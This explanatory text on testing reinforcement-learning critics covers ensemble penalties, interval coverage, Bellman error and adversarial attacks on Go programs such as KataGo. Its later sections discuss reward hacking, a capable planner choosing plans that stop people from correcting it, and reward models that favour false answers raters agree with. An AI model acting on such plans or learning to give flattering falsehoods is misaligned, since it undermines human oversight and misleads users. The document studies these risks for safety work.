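| 10 | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −3.49 |

At β = 0.25, the normal approximation falls below −1, the lowest score any model gave. Hahami and colleagues note this problem but still recommend the approximation for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score. Small ensembles also estimate the variance poorly. With five models and normally distributed scores, the typical error is about 71 per cent.

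The derivation doesn't prove that pessimism is right. Hahami and colleagues obtain μ + σ²/(2β), which rewards uncertainty, from a Bayesian interpretation of the same training objective. They choose the pessimistic version to prevent reward hacking. They also use the same β for the adversary and the policy's penalty, and acknowledge that the two could differ.

As with ensembles of critics, the penalty misses errors that all the models share. It also lowers the reward for answers that people disagree about, if the distribution includes that disagreement.

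The paper supports its proposal with the derivation and an example of a divided ten-model ensemble, but it doesn't train a language model on the new reward. It cites experiments by Coste and colleagues (2024) in which pessimistic ensembles reduced reward hacking. Those results support subtracting a penalty for disagreement, but Coste and colleagues tuned the size of the penalty, so the results don't establish that 1/(2β) is the right multiple.

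## Testing a critic before relying on it

Most experiments on critics measure how well the finished policy performs, which is weak evidence about the critic's predictions. A builder who wants to rely on those predictions, for instance to decide when a backup policy should take over, can test them in six steps:

1. Name the shift expected between training and use.
2. Compare predictions with realised returns, grouped by how often the training data contain similar states.
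3. Check that the predicted quantiles cover the stated share of outcomes.
4. Change one component at a time.
5. Search for states where the critic errs.
6. Measure how often the fallback triggers and what it costs.

### Naming the shift

To test a critic on unfamiliar inputs, the builder needs to specify how they differ from the training data. A critic trained on cars driving at up to 15 m/s might later be used with cars at 25 m/s, at a different junction or with a dirty camera, and each change needs its own test data. The builder can test the critic on faster cars by changing a simulator setting. Testing it on a new policy requires running that policy, and testing it against an opponent that looks for mistakes requires training one. Writing down each change and its range before the test stops the builder from picking favourable conditions after seeing the results.

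The builder also needs to choose the measure of similarity in advance. In a small grid, counting visits is enough. With continuous states, the builder can count training examples within a set distance, measured in quantities that affect the return, such as speeds and gaps between vehicles. If the critic takes an action as input, the distance should include the action, because an untried action in a familiar state is an unfamiliar input.

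### Comparing predictions with returns

From each test state, the builder runs the policy whose returns the critic predicts and adds up the discounted rewards. The run has to be long enough that the rewards after it ends would add little to the return. With γ = 0.99 and equal rewards at every step, the rewards after step 100 make up 37 per cent of the return, and those after step 500 make up less than 1 per cent.

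A single return is noisy. If the return is either 0 or 20 with equal chance, the correct prediction of 10 is off by 10 every time. Averaging the prediction minus the return over many states in a group cancels most of this noise and shows whether the critic tends to overestimate for that group.

A fixed dataset contains returns only for the behaviour policy. Importance weights can adjust those returns to evaluate another policy where the dataset covers the actions that policy would take. But the dataset can't be used to test the machine critic's estimate for full speed, because it has no records at that speed.

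*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows that the Bellman error, the average gap between a prediction and its one-step target, is a poor substitute for value error, although computing it takes no new runs. With γ = 0.99, a critic that is 1 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, because the errors in the prediction and its target nearly cancel. If the critic is instead randomly 1 too high or 1 too low, its predictions are just as far off, but its Bellman error is about 1. At this γ, a critic with an average Bellman error of 1 can have an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

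Even that loose connection disappears when data are missing. When the machine critic values a recorded step at 17.2 instead of 10, its Bellman error there is still zero, because the target contains the same inflated estimate for full speed.

The researchers found the same problem in experiments on standard benchmarks. Critics trained to minimise the Bellman error directly had lower Bellman errors than critics trained towards fixed targets, but their value estimates were less accurate. This happened even with a million transitions from the target policy. With data from another policy, the Bellman error came close to zero, but the value estimates for recorded state-action pairs were still far from the true values.

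### Checking the intervals

A distributional critic also predicts how far returns should vary, and the builder can check this by counting. The range from the 5 per cent quantile to the 95 per cent quantile should contain 90 per cent of realised returns. Suppose a test gives these results:

| States | Number tested | Returns inside the 90% interval | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common in training | 900 | 810 | 90% |
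| Rare in training | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| All | 1,000 | 865 | 86.5% |

The small overall shortfall comes entirely from the rare states, where the intervals miss nearly half of the outcomes. If half of the states in deployment were of the rare kind, coverage would fall to 72.5 per cent. Widening every interval slightly could hide the problem. If that raised the number of common states covered from 810 to 845 but left coverage of the rare states at 55 per cent, overall coverage would be exactly 90 per cent.

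Chance can't explain the result for the rare states. If the true coverage were 90 per cent, 100 independent tests would give about 90 hits, with a standard deviation of 3. Ten tests would have been too few, because even correct intervals would give 7 or fewer hits about 7 per cent of the time. The tests also have to be independent. States from the same episode share much the same outcome, so it is safer to take one from each episode.

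The builder should count misses on each side separately. Among 100 rare states, a correct critic would have about 5 returns below its 90% interval and 5 above. If there are 45 misses and 41 fall below, the critic is mostly overestimating. If they split evenly, the interval is too narrow. Average width also matters, because an interval that spans every possible return has full coverage but is useless.

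Counting hits doesn't work for games that end in a win or a loss. If the predicted chance of winning is 0.99, both quantiles equal a win, so the interval contains only one outcome. The builder should instead collect the positions where the critic predicts about a 0.99 chance of winning and check that about 99 per cent of them end in a win, again separately for common and rare positions.

### Why the task score can mislead

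A policy that picks the highest-valued action can score well even when the critic's values are wrong, because its choice depends only on how the actions rank. If two actions are worth 10 and 7 and the critic values them at 110 and 107, the policy still picks the better one. The same critic would be useless for deciding whether to hand control to a person, because that decision depends on the values themselves. A policy may also score well only because the test episodes never reached the states the critic misjudges.

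Small errors in a critic can ruin a policy. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching a charger, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Wasting one step lowers the return by about 1 per cent, so a critic with errors of 2 per cent can give waiting a higher value than moving at every step, and the robot never arrives.

With continuous actions, the critic's slope matters too. If a critic equals the true value plus 0.01 × sin(1000a), where a is the action, its error never exceeds 0.01, but its slope is wrong by up to 10. An actor that follows this slope will get stuck at a local maximum created by the sine term. This is why Debes and Tuytelaars train the slope directly.

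### Changing one component at a time

A builder who adds quantiles, a larger network and an ensemble all at once can't tell which of them helped. Each comparison should keep the data, tuning effort and number of seeds the same, and report the critic's errors alongside the task score. The March 2026 comparison of flow-matching critics, which changed only the loss, is a good example.

Detecting a small difference in performance takes many runs. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), a study of agents for the card game Legends of Code and Magic, reports that a win rate measured over 1,000 games is uncertain by about 3 percentage points. The study therefore fixed the number of games in advance, which prevents a team from stopping as soon as its agent is ahead.

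In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) ran controlled experiments to find out what limits offline learning. They studied methods that first train a critic and then extract a policy from it, which let them vary the amount of data for each stage separately. The study covers eight simulated environments and 15,488 training runs.

They compared three ways of extracting a policy. Weighted copying is the method IQL normally uses. The constrained gradient method moves the policy towards higher values and penalizes it for departing from the recorded actions. Sampling draws several actions from an imitation policy and takes the one with the highest value. The table gives scores averaged over all the amounts of data, and its IQL and SARSA labels refer only to how the critic was trained.

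| Task and critic | Weighted copying | Constrained gradient | Sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker, exploratory data, IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data, SARSA | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| Kitchen robot, IQL | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Robot arm with camera, IQL | 23 | 20 | 14 |
| Four-legged robot in a large maze, IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Four-legged robot in a large maze, SARSA | 0 | 0 | 0 |

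On the walker, the constrained gradient scored nearly twice as high as weighted copying when the critic was trained the same way. Across the study, the choice of extraction method often mattered more than the choice of critic. The large maze was the exception, because every extraction method scored 0 there with a SARSA critic.

Park and colleagues give several reasons why weighted copying is weak. Its actions stay within the range of the recorded ones. A few transitions with very large weights can dominate training, which leads to overfitting on small datasets. And because every weight is positive, an expressive network may memorise all the recorded actions, good and bad.

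To see how policies fail in use, the researchers then let agents trained offline continue learning online on six tasks and measured how far each policy's actions were from an expert's. In many cases, this distance stayed about the same on states from the dataset but shrank on states the policy itself visited. The distance on visited states was also the better predictor of performance. This suggests that the offline policies were already about as good as they would get on familiar states and lost performance mainly on new ones.

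More varied data helped. Datasets from an expert with more random noise added to its actions generally produced better policies, even though the recorded actions were worse. The researchers also improved many policies without new training data by adjusting each action during use:

a ← a + β × (slope of Q with respect to a)

where β sets the size of the adjustment. The critic stayed frozen, so it must have held information about the new states that the policy had failed to use. But the adjustment follows the critic wherever it points, and on a task where the critic is wrong about new states, it would make the policy worse.

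The study doesn't show that critic errors are harmless. It measured policy accuracy rather than value accuracy, covered only methods that train the critic first, and tuned the extraction setting separately for each amount of data. Later work has put some of the emphasis back on the critic. In a December 2025 essay, Park attributes failures on long tasks to accumulated bootstrapping errors, which fits the result in the large maze. In the flow-matching comparison, changing only the critic's loss changed success rates on some tasks.

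### Searching for errors

Random test states rarely include those where the critic does worst, so the builder also needs to search for them. One way is to freeze the critic and train a second agent whose reward is the critic's prediction minus the return that follows. In a game, the builder can instead train the second agent to win. The builder then keeps the states the second agent finds as permanent tests.

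Training an opponent specifically to beat an agent can reveal differences that ordinary evaluation misses. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, agents that were closely matched in games against each other differed by 28 points when each faced an opponent trained this way. The researchers ran that training only once per defence, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

A critic trained to fix the errors that one search found may still fail against a new search, and the best evidence on this comes from Go. In the original attack on KataGo, the program still predicted a win with high confidence long after it had lost. KataGo's developer then began starting a small share of self-play games from looped positions, 0.08 per cent at first and later a few tenths of a per cent.

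In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the hardened program and two further defences. In one, they alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new attackers against each defence.

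| Defended program | New attack | Defender's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Loop | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Loop | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Loop, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Loop | 65,536 | 78% |

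The hardened KataGo never lost to the original attacker, so testing it against that attacker alone would have given a perfect result. After nine rounds of training, the defender lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attackers it had trained against. The separate attacker in the table then beat it with less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train the defender.

The defences made attacks harder. The separate attacker won only 4 per cent of games when the defender searched 4,096 steps per move. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project, reports that the loop attack's win rate against the December 2023 network dropped from 65 to 27 per cent at 65,536 steps. These win rates measure whole programs, so they don't separate errors in the value head from errors in the choice of moves.

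Most of the new attacks were variations on the loop. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains that loops differ in size, in the groups they enclose and in how many free points each group has, so the number of possible fights is enormous. The network's training on ordinary fights in self-play doesn't carry over to loops. Each attacker stops searching after it finds one or two of the many remaining flaws.

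In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo's developer found that the network's predictions didn't change when he switched to a different version of the rule. He suspects that the network overgeneralises from ordinary games, where the same shape is fairly common and almost always harmless. A test that grouped positions by how often similar shapes occur in training could therefore have classed this one as familiar.

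Later changes to the network's design also had partial success. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, mixed convolutional and transformer layers and trained the network on a million human games. The attack probability was 23.91 per cent, compared with 70.44 per cent for a purely convolutional network. They measured this on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, so the result shows better handling of a known attack. Training a new attacker against the mixed network would be a harder test.

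The same pattern appears outside Go. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack on a network that identifies errors in a quantum computer. After retraining, successful attacks at the weakest point fell from 36,610 to 1,339, but a new attacker found another weak point.

After each repair, a builder should train a new attacker and record how much computing it needs to succeed. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, and they think that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure. The obstacle is finding those attacks. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders.

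### Measuring the fallback

An alarm that hands control to a backup policy needs its own test, because it can detect rare states but hardly distinguish those where the critic's interval misses the return. Suppose the alarm flags 36 of the 900 common states in the coverage example (4 per cent) and 60 of the 100 rare ones, including 30 of the 45 rare states with returns outside the interval. Flagging 60 rare states at random would have caught 27 of those 45 on average. Among the 40 rare states where the agent still acts on the critic, the interval covers the return in 25, or 62.5 per cent.

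How often the alarm goes off in deployment depends on how often rare states occur. If they make up 1 per cent of 10,000 states, the same alarm goes off 396 times in common states and 60 times in rare ones. Most alarms then occur in common states, where the critic is reliable, and a human supervisor may start ignoring them.

To measure the alarm's effect, the builder can run the same episodes with the alarm, without it, and with the fallback triggered at random, equally often. The random trigger is needed because a cautious backup policy may prevent accidents whenever it takes over, even if the alarm's timing is poor. The results should include lost time as well as accidents. With both EQN limits, for example, Hoel and colleagues' truck avoided collisions but took about 50% longer to cross.

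States found by an attacker are also useful for testing an ensemble alarm. The alarm may pass a test on rare states but fail to go off in the attacker's states, where its critics may share the same error.

### Situations that nobody can test safely

All six steps assume that the builder can put the agent in the situation and see what happens. Some researchers in AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, argue that this assumption fails where it matters most. They consider a system that plans by looking for actions its critic rates highly.

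The critic learns from rewards in situations where people can watch the system, correct it and switch it off. If the system becomes much more capable, its options may include plans that would stop people from correcting it. The training data contain no outcomes of such plans, and trying one to check the critic's prediction could cause the disaster that the test is supposed to prevent. Checking the critic against the existing rewards isn't enough, because many different critics would fit them equally well but value those plans differently. The builder therefore has to trust the critic's estimates for these plans without being able to test them safely.

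The critic needn't be right about such plans if the system never acts on its estimates for them. A pessimistic learner, for example, avoids running the machine at full speed even without an accurate estimate of what full speed is worth. A builder could similarly restrict a system to well-tested kinds of action or require human approval for anything else. This is probably the most practical answer, but it gives up the benefits of good new plans. It also depends on recognising which plans are new, and the gift attack worked in a position that looked ordinary.

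Smaller versions of a situation can also reveal the same fault. Tseng and colleagues' vision-transformer program misjudged loops even on an 11 × 11 board, so a tester could have found that weakness without a full-sized game. Testers may likewise get early warning of more dangerous behaviour from simulations and weaker systems. These tests help only if the fault appears in the smaller version, and a clean result can't rule out a fault that only a more capable system would have.

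Another objection is that the argument describes few current systems. Language models learn from a great deal of human text before any reinforcement learning, which may make their responses to new situations more human-like than those of a critic trained from scratch. Many also train or run without a critic, which weakens the claim that a critic's errors will directly determine the plan. But the rewards still shape the policy, and Park and colleagues' results suggest that policies, too, often make mistakes in unfamiliar states.

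The argument shows that good test results can't guarantee how a critic will behave in situations outside the tests. It leaves open how likely the critic is to assign high values to dangerous plans. The Go results make that worry more plausible, because even strong programs kept failing in a game where testing is easy. However, the attackers in those results could play against a fixed program as often as they liked, which is a harsher test than most deployments.

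### An accurate prediction of the wrong reward

A critic can also predict the reward perfectly when the reward does not match what people want. Every test described here compares predictions with the rewards the agent collects, so none of them would detect that mismatch.

With language models, the reward often comes from a reward model trained on human comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual assumption, that the probability of a person preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

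1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers. If people prefer an answer 88 per cent of the time, its reward is about 2 higher. Only the difference matters, since adding 100 to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged.

Suppose 88 per cent of raters prefer a false answer that fits what they already believe to a true one that contradicts it. The reward model might then score the false answer 3 and the true answer 1. A critic that predicts these scores exactly trains the policy to give the false answer. A less accurate critic that predicts 1.5 for the false answer and 2 for the true one favours the true answer, so correcting that critic's errors would make the policy less honest.

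Predicting a distribution doesn't help, because the distribution would be centred on the same rewards. More data and correct importance weights would bring the critic's estimates closer to 3 and 1. An ensemble of critics would agree on those values, so it wouldn't trigger the alarm.

The usual penalty for moving away from a reference model offers only partial protection. If the reference model gives each answer half the time and the penalty has a strength of 1, the best policy gives the false answer 88 per cent of the time. Raising the strength to 4 lowers this to 62 per cent. A stronger penalty reduces the damage, but it also limits what the model can learn from correct rewards.

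The two faults partly overlap, because a reward model is itself a predictor. When its scores on unfamiliar answers differ from the ratings people would give, those are ordinary prediction errors, and better data, ensembles and tests on rare cases can all reduce them. These methods can't close the gap between those ratings and what the same people would want if they knew the facts.

Better rewards can narrow that second gap. Developers can give raters more time, let them check sources or use another AI system to point out mistakes. They can also audit the reward by comparing it with experts' careful judgements of a sample of answers, again separately for common and rare kinds of answer. In the example, an expert who knew the facts would catch the false answer. The audit can't check the reward for answers that no available expert can judge.
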